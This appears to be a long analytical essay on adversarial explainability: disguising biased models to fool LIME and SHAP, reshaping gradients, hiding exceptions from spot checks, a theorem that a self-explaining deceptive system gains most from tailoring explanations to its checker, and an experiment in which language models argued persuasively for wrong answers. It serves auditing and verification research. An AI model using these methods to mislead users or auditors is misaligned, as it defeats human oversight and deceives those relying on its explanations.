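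The theorem requires a smooth network whose gradient doesn't come too close to zero. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, and the surface has a kink with infinite curvature where two pieces meet, so the bound gives no limit. The model that picks the larger number has such a kink wherever $x_1 = x_2$.

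The number of features matters too. If $H$ is the matrix of the output's second derivatives, a small change $\delta$ to the input changes the gradient by approximately $H\delta$. For a linear model $H$ is zero, so changing the input does not change the gradient. For other models, Ghorbani and colleagues argue that many tiny changes add up. If $n$ features have equal weights that form a vector of length 1, changing every feature by $\epsilon$ moves their weighted sum by $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so the sum moves by almost $400\epsilon$, compared with $\epsilon$ in a model with one feature. In the simple model they use to show this, the change multiplies all the scores by the same factor. This explains why the number of features matters but not why the ranking of pixels changes.

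They also found that the changes that alter an explanation fastest can be quite different from those that alter the prediction fastest. So a network trained to keep its labels under attack may not keep its explanations.

Since sharp bends cause the problem, Dombrowski and colleagues suggest calculating the explanation on a copy of the network with its kinks rounded off. The upper limit on the curvature falls in proportion to the rounding. In their experiments, this recovered the original explanations of manipulated images and made explanations much harder to manipulate when the attacker knew about the defence. The proof covers only the gradient method, and the evidence for the other methods is experimental.

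However, the rounded copy is a different model. For the model that picks the larger number, a heavily rounded copy gives each number about half the importance at both (1.001, 1) and (1, 1.001). This answer is stable and perhaps more useful to the reader, but it doesn't describe what the original model does at either input.

### Changes to the model

A dishonest provider can change the explanation by altering the model instead of the input. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) started with models that decided by race alone, or by gender alone for the German credit data, and built disguised versions that seemed to rely on one or two harmless features. The disguise works because LIME and SHAP query the model on altered inputs that don't look like real ones, so the model can answer those queries differently from real cases.

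The table shows how often the disguise removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation. The last column shows how often the version built to fool SHAP agreed with the original biased model on held-out cases.

| Data | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features | Agreement with the biased model (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
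| Communities and Crime, 1,994 communities | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German credit, 1,000 applicants | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME originally gave race a coefficient of -0.42 and every other feature zero. After the change, it gave race zero and the harmless feature 0.42.

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. Because its attributions must add up to a fixed total, they tend to spread over several features when no single one stands out. To fool SHAP, the provider also had to give up some of the biased model's decisions, since the disguised model differed from the biased one in 9% to 25% of cases. The versions built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as the biased model, but they did not fool SHAP. An auditor might therefore benefit from keeping her choice of method secret, although some versions built to fool SHAP also fooled LIME.

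The disguised models still discriminated on all real cases in the LIME experiments and on most in the SHAP experiments. An auditor could have discovered this without any explanation by comparing decisions across groups, which supports Bordt and colleagues' view that direct tests serve an examiner better than explanations do.

Gradients don't depend on altered inputs, but a provider can reshape them as well. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) starts from the fact that real data fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible inputs. Suppose two features are equal in every real case. For any number $c$, the model

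$$f(x_1, x_2) = (1-c)\,x_1 + c\,x_2$$

then gives the same output on every real case, because $x_1 = x_2$. Its gradient is $(1-c,\, c)$. With $c = 0$ all the importance goes to the first feature, with $c = 1$ it all goes to the second, and with $c = 100$ the scores are -99 and 100. The provider can choose whichever he likes without changing a single real decision.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* relies on a theorem that generalises this. A function defined on the surface of real data can be extended to the whole space with any slopes at right angles to the surface. The slope along the surface stays fixed, which is why the two scores in the example always add up to 1. An explanation that uses only the directions in which real data vary would resist this attack, but an auditor would have to know those directions.

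Sarpong and Commey trace many such failures to assumptions that users rarely see, and propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who report attributions. A checklist like this would make a provider disclose its reference data, but not how its model treats inputs that no real applicant could produce.

### Certified stability

The defences so far have been tested against known attacks, and a new attack might defeat them. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, seek a provable guarantee instead. They take the highest-scoring features in an attribution as the explanation and run the classifier on those features alone, with all the others set to zero. The explanation is *stable* if restoring any combination of the zeroed features leaves the predicted class unchanged.

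Ordinary explanations often fail this test. In one photograph, the quarter of the image that SHAP ranked highest was enough for a network to classify it as a goldfish. Restoring a single square patch changed the classification to axolotl, a kind of salamander. The image has 64 such patches. If an explanation selects 16 of them, each of the other 48 can be restored or left out, which gives $2^{48}$ combinations, or about 280 trillion, too many to test one by one.

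Xue and colleagues avoid testing them by replacing the classifier with a smoothed version, which averages the original classifier's outputs over many runs. Each run keeps each feature with probability $\lambda$ and deletes it otherwise. Restoring one feature can only affect the runs that keep it, which are a fraction $\lambda$ of the total. In each of those runs a class probability can change by at most 1, so one restored feature changes the average by at most $\lambda$, and $r$ restored features change it by at most $r\lambda$.

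Let $\Delta$ be the lead of the top class over the second. Each restored feature can lower the top class by $\lambda$ and raise the second by $\lambda$, so the lead shrinks by at most $2\lambda$. The prediction is safe as long as the number of restored features stays below

$$r = \frac{\Delta}{2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1/8$ and a lead of 0.8, this gives 3.2, so an adversary can restore any three patches without changing the smoothed classifier's answer. This worst-case guarantee is small. A lead can't exceed 1, so at $\lambda = 1/8$ the guarantee can't cover more than four patches, even for a perfectly confident classifier.

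A second guarantee, with the same formula, covers removing unselected features from the complete image. If both guarantees reach 24 patches, they meet halfway and together cover all 280 trillion combinations. But a reach of 24 requires $\lambda$ to be at most 1/48, and the classifier would then receive on average 1.3 of the 64 patches in each run. It's hard to imagine an image classifier being accurate with so few patches.

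Xue and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from smoothing as small, but Jin, Xue and colleagues later call the trade-off severe in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025). These judgements may refer to different amounts of smoothing, because a smaller $\lambda$ gives a stronger guarantee but makes it harder to tell classes apart. At $\lambda = 0$ the classifier always receives a blank image and gives the same answer. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a provider who keeps using the original has no guarantee.

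Jin and colleagues propose a weaker property that needs no smoothing. They ask what fraction of the ways to restore up to $r$ features leaves the prediction unchanged, and estimate it by trying random ones. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the true fraction with confidence $1-\delta$, it's enough to try

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

combinations. An error of at most 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 tries, whatever the size of the network or the image. They also prove that mild smoothing raises a lower bound on this fraction, and report that it costs little accuracy.

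They say the same sampling can certify the original, stricter kind of stability, but they prove something weaker. If 299 random combinations all leave the prediction unchanged, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of all combinations change it. With 48 unselected patches, there are 213,053 ways to restore up to four of them, so up to 2,130 combinations could still change the prediction, and an adversary needs only one. A computer could try all 213,053, but there are more than 8 billion ways to restore up to ten patches.

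Even a perfect stability guarantee is little evidence that an explanation is good. Xue and colleagues point out that an explanation that selects every feature is always stable, because there are no features left to restore. A method that returns the same heatmap for every image would survive every attack by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues, but nobody could learn anything from it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, treats continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations) as a separate criterion from fidelity to the model.

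Requiring a short explanation rules out the one that selects every feature. Xue and colleagues look for short selections by adding features in order of their scores until the guarantees hold, but the result may not be short.

Their guarantee also doesn't cover the attacks described earlier, because it concerns which of an image's actual pixels the classifier receives, whereas an input attacker changes the pixels' values. The altered photograph of the truck is a new image, and the cloud could be a stable explanation of it, as the truck could be of the original. The guarantee doesn't rule out a dishonest provider either. When it covers only a few restored patches, it describes how the model treats mostly blank images. A model could assign the same class to those images and to complete photographs for unrelated reasons.

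### The cost of checking explanations

An auditor could instead check explanations against the model's other decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied an auditor or group of users who pool the decisions and explanations they have received and look for contradictions. A local explanation describes how the model behaves in a region around one input. An example is that among applicants similar to this one, the model approves those with an income above 40,000. Other decisions in the same region can confirm or contradict this description. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved upper and lower bounds on the number of queries the auditor needs, and concluded that this number can be impractically large, especially for data with many features.

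The number depends on how much of the data falls inside each region. If a region contains 1% of all applicants, a pool of 1,000 decisions will include about ten that test the explanation. If it contains one applicant in a million, the same pool will almost certainly include none, so the bank could have invented the explanation without contradicting anything the auditor has seen.

Regions this small are easy to get. If there are 20 independent features and the region covers half the range of each, it contains $2^{-20}$ of the data, or roughly one case in a million. The auditor then needs about 2.4 million cases for a 90% chance of finding at least one inside it. With 30 features, she needs about 2.5 billion. Larger regions take fewer cases to check, but a simple rule is less likely to hold throughout one.

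Many explanations don't specify the region in which they hold. A gradient describes how the model responds to very small changes, but doesn't define how small. If an auditor finds a nearby applicant whom the model treats differently, the provider can always answer that the applicant wasn't near enough.

If the auditor can submit her own inputs, she can place them inside the region instead of waiting for real cases to fall there. But a model may be able to recognise artificial inputs, as it did in the experiments of Slack and colleagues. They varied how well the model's detector could tell altered inputs from real ones, measured by a score from 0 to 1. When the score was low, LIME and SHAP both correctly reported race as the most important feature. LIME was easy to fool once the score passed 0.8. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid the bias completely in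 its explanations.

An auditor can therefore defend herself by making her queries realistic. She needs good data on real applicants to do this, and the provider usually has more of it than she does.

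## The argument that a dishonest explainer has the advantage

An auditor could in principle obtain data on real applicants as good as the bank's. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, argue that she would still be at a disadvantage, because an explanation must be simpler than the model to be useful, and whoever supplies it can choose what to leave out. A year earlier, Brcic had conjectured with Juric and Sandic that explainability gives no guarantees against adversaries. The 2021 paper contains a theorem on the subject, the "unfairness of explainability", whose premises one can examine separately.

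### The theorem

Besides the explainer and the checker, Brcic and Yampolskiy describe a separate decision maker, such as a bank's model. The checker needs the explanation because she can't follow the model's whole computation.

The argument starts from the claim that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is its execution trace (the complete computation from the inputs to the decision) or something equivalent. For a large neural network, the trace is a list of billions of multiplications and additions. Any account that a person can read is simpler than the trace, and many simpler accounts fit the same decision. Some make the decision look harmless and others make it look harmful, so the choice among them can determine the checker's verdict.

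Now suppose the decision maker profits when the checker accepts a harmful decision. Brcic and Yampolskiy call this profit *malignant gain*. Let $D$ be the decision, $A$ the explanation, $V(A)$ the checker's verdict and $f$ the gain. In the *self-explaining* case, one party makes the decision and also explains it, as a language model does when it gives reasons for its own answer. The most it can gain is

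$$\max_{D,\,A}\; f(D, V(A)).$$

In the *inferred* case, a separate explainer $E$ produces the explanation, for example when an auditor runs SHAP on a bank's model. The decision maker controls only the decision, and can gain at most

$$\max_{D}\; f(D, V(E(D))).$$

An adversary can gain no more when a separate explainer $E$ explains its decisions than when it explains them itself, provided that it could have given the same explanations as $E$. Suppose a bank can choose one of three harmful decisions, which would earn it 100, 60 and 20. If a separate explainer would expose the problem with the first but miss the problems with the other two, the bank can gain 60. If the bank writes the explanations itself and can find a convincing one for each decision, it can gain 100.

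The theorem has two parts:

- (a) Short of the execution trace, the checker can't tell which of the explanations consistent with a decision is the right one.
- (b) The malignant gain increases with the quality of the decision maker's models of $f$, the explainer and the checker.

For part (a), Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that many different models could have produced any given set of outputs. They rely on David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems, under which all learning methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely.

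The argument for part (b) starts with a decision maker that knows nothing about the gain, the explainer or the checker. For such a decision maker, no strategy for deceiving the checker is better on average than any other. But a system in real use has some of this information, because its developers built it for a particular task and may have tailored its explanations to particular users. The information it needs for this can also help it mislead those users. If it had perfect models of the explainer and the checker, only the problem itself and its own computing ability would limit its gain.

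The paper includes a table rating how well established each result is, and it lists this theorem as a "proof sketch". One gap is that Brcic and Yampolskiy don't specify how closely an explanation has to match the decisions to count as consistent with them.

### Do the premises hold?

The premise about the execution trace is too strong. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, had himself given an example of a correct explanation that isn't a trace. A chess program sacrifices its queen and explains the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. The forced checkmate shows that the move was right, however the program found it, and a dishonest program couldn't fake it. Similarly, "income above 50,000, no defaults" can be a true and complete statement of what guarantees a loan, even if the model has a million other parameters.

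The premise is more plausible if an explanation has to describe everything that caused the decision. But even such a trace wouldn't give the checker all she wants, because it covers only one input. It also can't show why the bank built the model as it did. For example, it might show that a postcode lowered an applicant's score, but not that the bank included postcodes because they correlate with ethnicity.

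The premise that many accounts fit the same decisions is correct. Suppose a model approves or rejects applicants using three yes-or-no features, and the checker has seen its decisions for five of the eight possible kinds of applicant. The model could approve or reject each of the other three kinds, so eight different rules fit what the checker has seen.

| High income | No past default | Man | Decision |
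|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approved |
| yes | no | yes | refused |
| yes | no | no | refused |
| no | yes | yes | refused |
| no | no | no | refused |
| yes | yes | no | not seen |
| no | yes | no | not seen |
| no | no | yes | not seen |

A rule approves or refuses each of the eight kinds, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. The five decisions leave three kinds open, so $2^3 = 8$ rules still fit. One of them is "approve anyone with a high income and no past default". Another is "approve any man with a high income and no past default". Half of the eight rules approve a woman with a high income and no default, and half refuse her. If all eight are equally likely, the five known decisions give no information about how the model would treat her, which is a small example of the no-free-lunch result.

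With 20 such features and 1,000 different applicants on record, the number of rules that fit has more than 315,000 digits. More rules also fit if an explanation may be slightly wrong. In the table's example, allowing a rule to contradict one of the five decisions raises the number from eight to 48.

Part (a) therefore holds for a checker who sees only past decisions and assumes nothing about the model. Assumptions can help her a lot, as Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge. If she knows that the rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, only two of the eight rules remain, the harmless one and the one that requires the applicant to be a man. If she can also query the model, she can submit an application from a woman with a high income and no default to learn which of the two it is. But a dishonest provider chooses the model and may choose one that violates her assumptions.

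Part (b) needs a small correction, because knowing the checker better never reduces the provider's average gain but doesn't always increase it. Suppose a harmful decision is worth 100 to him, and exactly one of four possible explanations would convince her. He gains 25 on average if he picks one at random, 50 if he knows enough about her to rule out two of the wrong ones, and 100 if he knows her perfectly. But if none of the four would convince her, he gains nothing, however well he knows her. The claim that better knowledge never reduces his gain assumes that she doesn't change her behaviour when she realises that he has studied her.

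This suggests a defence. A checker who accepts a queen sacrifice only with a proof of checkmate is safe from a program that knows her weaknesses. Part (b) is a serious warning when she has to rely on her impression of an explanation. A separate explainer doesn't by itself protect her either. The disguised models of Slack and colleagues are an example of the inferred case. The provider left LIME and SHAP unchanged and exploited his knowledge of how they query a model.

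### Spot checks

A checker can treat an explanation as a prediction. If the bank says that it approves everyone with a high income and no past default, she can submit new applications and see whether the model follows this rule. Suppose it deviates from the rule in 1% of cases. The chance that 300 randomly chosen applications all miss the deviation is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05,$$

so she has a 95% chance of catching the bank. She doesn't need to understand the model for this, though the model must not be able to recognise her applications as tests.

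She does need an explanation that makes definite predictions. "Income was the most important factor" is compatible with almost any decision on the next applicant. An explanation is falsifiable if some observation could prove it wrong, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* lists the lack of clear criteria for falsifiability as an open problem. This matters partly because a wrong explanation can lead people to blame the wrong party for a mistake.

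Spot checks are unlikely to catch a single exception that the provider has chosen. Suppose the model has 60 yes-or-no features and follows the stated rule except for one combination of all 60, which it always approves for a loan. There are more than a billion billion combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 36,500 years, so random queries are practically certain to miss the exception. The provider only has to tell an accomplice which combination to use. A checker with access to the model's code or weights could look for the exception there.

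How much this matters depends on what one decision is worth. Spot checks limit the gain from many small wrongs but not from one large one. A bank that cheats one applicant in a hundred out of 1,000 euros gains a million euros from 100,000 applicants, but 300 checks would probably expose it. A developer who hides one exception that approves a loan of 10 million euros gains ten times as much, and such checks would almost certainly miss the exception.

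Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open how large the malignant gain can be, meaning how many harmful behaviours a plausible explanation can cover up given a limit on its complexity. They expect the number to rise as the explanation becomes simpler relative to the real process, but they don't prove it. They still consider probabilistic guarantees attainable, and they compare the question of how much certainty is enough to Pascal's wager, in which a small probability matters because so much is at stake. A checker also isn't limited to random queries, since in an interactive proof a weak checker can verify some claims by questioning a far more powerful party.

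### Are some decisions impossible to explain?

In 2019, Yampolskiy made the broader claim that *unexplainability* and *incomprehensibility* apply to superintelligent systems in unrestricted domains. He defines unexplainability to mean that no explanation of certain decisions can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. He accepts that simple systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe, are explainable.

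His main example is a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a loan. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and all the network's weights would be useless to her. He argues that one listing only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

That is true of some decisions but not others. Suppose a model approves a loan if the score is above 100, two facts add 60 points each, and each of the other 98 adds or subtracts at most 0.2. Together, those 98 facts can lower the score by at most 19.6 points, so it can't fall below 100.4. The two main facts therefore guarantee the approval, even though the other 98 also contributed to the score. This explanation is accurate and short, and anyone can check it.

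In a more general argument, Yampolskiy treats an explanation as lossless compression, which makes a file smaller without losing information. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits but only $2^N - 1$ shorter strings, so no lossless method can shorten all of them. He concludes that some decisions have no complete explanation that is shorter than the model and its data. But the counting argument doesn't show that any decision of a real AI system is among the strings that can't be shortened, and an explanation of one decision doesn't need to preserve the whole model.

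He also considers a system that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that it would sometimes have to pass over the best decision, and that doing so might be unsafe. Rudin disputes that interpretability leads to worse decisions on structured data, but her examples don't settle whether it would in the superintelligent systems he has in mind.

Another argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy reasons that if decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. He admits that the correspondence need not preserve what the decisions are about, but I think he states this too mildly.

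A network computes its output for a given input in a finite number of steps, so running the network proves what that output is. Whether the decision was good is a separate question, and Gödel's theorem doesn't show that this question is unanswerable for any particular loan or diagnosis. Two years later, Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves marked both unexplainability and incomprehensibility as not proven.

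Incomprehensibility is more convincing as a practical problem. Yampolskiy points out that anyone can in principle convert a neural network into a huge decision tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. The proof in the chess example can also become too long for people to follow. If the opponent has two possible replies at each of 11 turns, a proof of checkmate in 12 covers 2,048 lines of play. With 30 replies at each turn, it covers almost 18 million billion. But a computer program can check that each step of a proof is valid without understanding the proof. A proof that no human can follow may therefore still support a worst-case guarantee, if people understand the statement it proves.

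### Rice's theorem and fixed networks

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can ever prove 100% safety. One of their reasons is Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The proof starts by assuming that a detector could tell, for every program, whether it would ever do something harmful. Someone could then take any program that only does arithmetic and add an instruction to do something harmful when it finishes. The new program would do something harmful if and only if the arithmetic finishes, so the detector could tell whether any such program finishes. But Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so the detector cannot exist.

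The theorem concerns all programs, including those that may run forever. A trained network with fixed weights is much simpler because it performs the same limited number of steps on every input, and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs of a given size. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, there are $256^{784}$ inputs, a number with 1,889 digits. A program that tried them all would eventually finish and give the right answer, so any property that it can test on each input is decidable for this network. Trying them all would take too long to be possible in practice, and even the cleverer methods of verification tools can be too slow.

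Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program. Engineers can design a program to make the proof easy, and a verification tool can leave some cases undecided.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts this for simple systems. He writes that people can verify a static tic-tac-toe program from its source code and that it is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". He is pessimistic about a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which he thinks people can hope to make safer but not 100% safe. A proof about one version of such a system wouldn't automatically cover the next. Many systems fall between these two cases. A language model with a fixed limit on the length of its input and output is bounded, but if it can write and run programs without limits on time or memory, Rice's theorem applies to the combined system.

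Their other reason for ruling out complete safety is that nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. This argument is better because a proof about a network can't establish its own assumptions about the sensors and surroundings.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

The theorem assumes that the decision maker can find explanations that convince the checker. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could do this for wrong answers. The researchers took 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and picked a wrong answer to each that was only slightly worse than the correct one. They then told the models to convince an audience that the wrong answer was definitely correct. For example, GPT-3.5 argued that "trouble" was the answer to a question about what the government sometimes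 has too much of.

People rated how convincing the wrong answers were, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanations. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4, from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5 and from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude. All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's is large enough to matter much. The comparison between models is also doubtful, because the averages before the explanations should have been similar, but GPT-4's was below the other two by more than any of the averages rose.

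Ajwani and colleagues also used three other language models as judges. Two rated the wrong answers as more convincing after the explanations, and one didn't. But the reported averages are identical for all three explaining models, which is odd if the judges read different explanations, so this result deserves little weight.

Ajwani and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the methods of persuasion used in the explanations. On the everyday questions, 79% to 90% of explanations played up the wrong answer's advantages over the other options. On a separate task about whether one sentence follows from another, more than 90% reframed the question. Most of the models did poorly at finding alternative routes through a simple graph, and the researchers suggest that the explanations relied on more than logical deduction.

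The experiment shows that a model can make a wrong answer more convincing when someone asks it to, at least if the answer is nearly right and the reader has little reason to check. It doesn't show that models do this without being asked. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the numbers also don't show how persuasive current systems are.

In 2019, Yampolskiy predicted that advanced AI systems could tell highly believable lies tailored to the listener's knowledge and limitations. The manifesto *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* describes a similar danger that involves no intent to deceive. A medical system gives wrong advice, and a persuasive explanation leads the doctor to follow it. The manifesto suggests showing doctors explanations for opposing conclusions, much as a judge hears both sides. Yampolskiy had been surprised that anyone would propose exposing people to competing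 explanations from AI systems, since each could exploit their weaknesses. By 2021, however, he and Brcic were calling debate between AI systems an interesting idea.

The unfairness theorem doesn't imply the manifesto's warning that adversarial systems could gain without limit, although Brcic co-wrote both. In the theorem's proof, the problem limits what even a decision maker with perfect knowledge of the checker can gain. If a bank's model can approve at most 1,000 loans of up to 50,000 euros each, nobody can extract more than 50 million euros through it, even if the checker believes every explanation. That limit comes from what the model can do. The warning applies better to a system whose actions have no such limits.

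### Conditions for a truthful explanation

In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) build on the theorem and propose standards that would make it harder for a dishonest explainer to mislead a checker. They focus on systems that learn by trial and error to make a series of decisions. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a loan because of illegally obtained information but gives the customer a different reason that fits everything she knows, so she never learns that she could contest the decision in court.

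They set three conditions for truthful explanations:

- An explanation should be *proactive*, which means that it describes the likely consequences of a decision as well as the inputs that led to it.
- It should take account of people's *attitudes to risk*.
- It should state the *epistemological constraints* on the decision maker, such as missing information, limited computing power and shortcuts in its algorithm.

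The condition about risk addresses explanations that are true but misleading. Suppose one route to the station always takes 30 minutes, while another takes 20 minutes nine times out of ten and 110 minutes otherwise. The second route averages 29 minutes, so a navigation system could recommend it and truthfully explain that it is faster on average. That explanation leaves out the one-in-ten chance of a 110-minute trip, which someone with a train to catch would want to know about.

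The condition about consequences makes some lies easier to detect, because people can later compare the predicted consequences with what happened. But as Krajna and colleagues recognise, a system could still make a decision for its harmful long-term effects and justify it with harmless short-term ones. People may not discover the deception until the harm is done.

The paper illustrates the conditions with the problem of finding the shortest path between two points. In the simplest version, all distances are known, and the explanation can include a proof that no shorter path exists. For example, the system could label every junction with its distance from the start. If no road is shorter than the difference between the labels at its two ends, then no route to the destination can be shorter than the destination's label. The checker only has to look at each road once, and she doesn't have to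 trust the system or know how it found the path.

All of Krajna and colleagues' examples assume a system that solves its problem exactly. They leave approximate methods, which most AI systems use, to future research. With those methods, the checker depends on the system's own account of what it knew and could calculate, and they warn that the system could pretend to have limits in order to hide adversarial behaviour.

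## Explanations from an untrusted party that can be checked

A traveller who gets a route with a labelled map doesn't have to trust the system that drew it, because false labels would fail her check. Computer scientists have studied such arrangements since the 1980s as *interactive proofs*, in which an explainer tries to convince a checker, who is usually much less powerful, of a claim. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines them as exchanges of messages over a limited number of rounds, after which the checker accepts or rejects. The map is the simplest case, with one message and one check.

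### Completeness and soundness

Several rounds of questions can let a verifier check claims that she couldn't verify from a single message. Suppose a man says that two wines differ, but they taste the same to his friend. She tosses a coin to decide which one to pour, out of his sight, and asks him which it is. He can answer correctly every time if he tastes a difference, but otherwise he has to guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is $2^{-20}$, less than one in a million. If he gets all 20 right, she can be almost certain that the wines differ, even though she can't taste the difference herself.

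A good check has two properties:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest explainer can get the checker to accept it with high probability.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no explainer can get her to accept it with more than a small probability.

Each is easy to achieve without the other. A checker who accepts everything has perfect completeness, and one who rejects everything has perfect soundness.

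Soundness covers every possible explainer, even one who knows everything about the checker except the checker's secret coin tosses, so it removes the advantage that the unfairness theorem gives to such an explainer. But the guarantee requires a precise claim, and "this is why the model decided as it did" is too vague to check, so researchers have had to replace it with narrower claims.

### A helpful and a hostile explainer

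In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) check whether the features shown as an explanation carry information about the class. They start from a problem Jacovi and Goldberg found in text classifiers, where a selector can encode the label in its choice of words. The same can happen with images. Suppose photographs of boats and islands all contain sea and sky. If the selector shows the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, the classifier is always right, even though neither feature distinguishes boats from islands.

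The proposed solution adds an opponent. A program called Merlin selects features of the input to convince the classifier, Arthur, of the correct class, while a second program, Morgana, selects features of the same input to convince Arthur of the wrong one. Arthur sees only the features, not which program sent them, and can answer "don't know". Morgana can now exploit the code by showing the sky in a photograph of a boat, which leads Arthur to the wrong class. To avoid this mistake, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin can succeed only by showing the boat.

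Let $1-\epsilon_c$ be the completeness, meaning the share of inputs for which Arthur names the correct class from Merlin's features. Let $\epsilon_s$ be the share for which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class. Both refer to whichever of the two classes has the worse result, and an auditor can measure both on test data. The *precision* of a feature is the probability that another input containing it belongs to the same class. If the two classes are equally common, a precision of 0.5 means that the feature is worthless. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the average precision of Merlin's features is at least

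$$1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1-\epsilon_c + \kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}.$$

Here $B$ is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, and $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ describe the data and the strength of Morgana. If all three are 1, Arthur misses 5% of Merlin's cases and Morgana succeeds in 2% of hers, the average precision is at least

$$1 - 0.05 - \frac{0.02}{0.95 + 0.02} \approx 0.93.$$

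This is an average over inputs, so some individual explanations can be much worse. With an average of 0.93, up to 14% of inputs can have a feature with precision below 0.5.

The number $\kappa$ is needed because features can be spread unevenly over the classes. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with 14 images. The first class has six images with a different fish in each, and one image with six fruits. The second class has six images with one of those fruits in each, and one image with all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur answers accordingly. This fails only for the two images with six objects, so $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ are both 1/7. But each fish and each fruit appears in exactly one image of each class, so the precision is 0.5.

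With $\kappa = 1$, the formula would give a false lower bound of 0.71 on precision. The correct value is $\kappa = 6$, because the six fish are spread over six images in one class and concentrated in a single image in the other. This lowers the bound to 0.36. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, both error rates would fall to 1%, but the features would still be uninformative. Good completeness and soundness therefore don't guarantee informative features unless $\kappa$ is small.

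Wäldchen and colleagues say that nobody can currently confirm this for a real dataset. They prove that $\kappa$ can't exceed the number of features in one input, but that limit is too high to be useful. An image of 28 by 28 pixels contains roughly 784 patches of a given size, and $\kappa = 784$ lowers the guarantee from 0.93 to below 0.01. They conjecture that Merlin would find it computationally hard to exploit a dataset with a large $\kappa$.

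The other number, $\alpha$, compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed on inputs that contain one of Merlin's convincing features. Morgana can play imperfectly but has to find these features about as often as Merlin does, which can be impossible. Suppose each image in one class has a few bright pixels whose values add up to a certain number, and each image in the other class contains the same few pixels hidden among many others. Merlin can show the bright pixels in the first class. To find them in the other class, Morgana has to search for a set of pixels with the right sum, and nobody knows a fast general method for this. Arthur would then appear sound only because Morgana's search failed.

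For small tables of data, Morgana can try every selection of features. The census data in the experiments have 14 features, and there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of them. Trying them all makes Morgana perfect, so $\alpha$ is no longer a concern and only $\kappa$ remains.

The census experiment trained the programs to accept men and reject women while hiding that sex was the reason. Merlin could show only one feature per person and was penalized for showing sex. Without Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur correctly inferred sex from which feature it was shown. The experiment then added Morgana and required a soundness of at least 90%. Under a moderate penalty, Merlin went back to showing sex. Under a heavy penalty, Merlin hid sex, but Arthur was right only 45% of the time, so the discrimination stopped.

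For comparison, ordinary networks were trained on the same task to hide the influence of sex from six attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. They were about 98% accurate, and none of the methods gave sex much weight.

The census result depended on removing marital status and relationship from the data. When those features were available, Merlin mainly used relationship (which includes categories like "husband"), and Arthur reached 71% even with the heavy penalty. Relationship does carry information about sex, so this is consistent with the theorem, but someone still has to decide whether a feature the programs show is an acceptable reason.

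Wäldchen and colleagues also compared the formula with measured precision on handwritten digits, using pairs such as 2 and 4. The guarantee never exceeded the measured value. It was close to that value when Merlin could show many pixels, but weak when he could show only a few. These results support the assumptions about $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ for simple images of digits. Wäldchen and colleagues say that other datasets need testing.

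A later system, *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), lets Merlin and Morgana choose concepts instead of pixels. Concepts are easier to read, but another program extracts them from the image, and the checker has to trust that program too.

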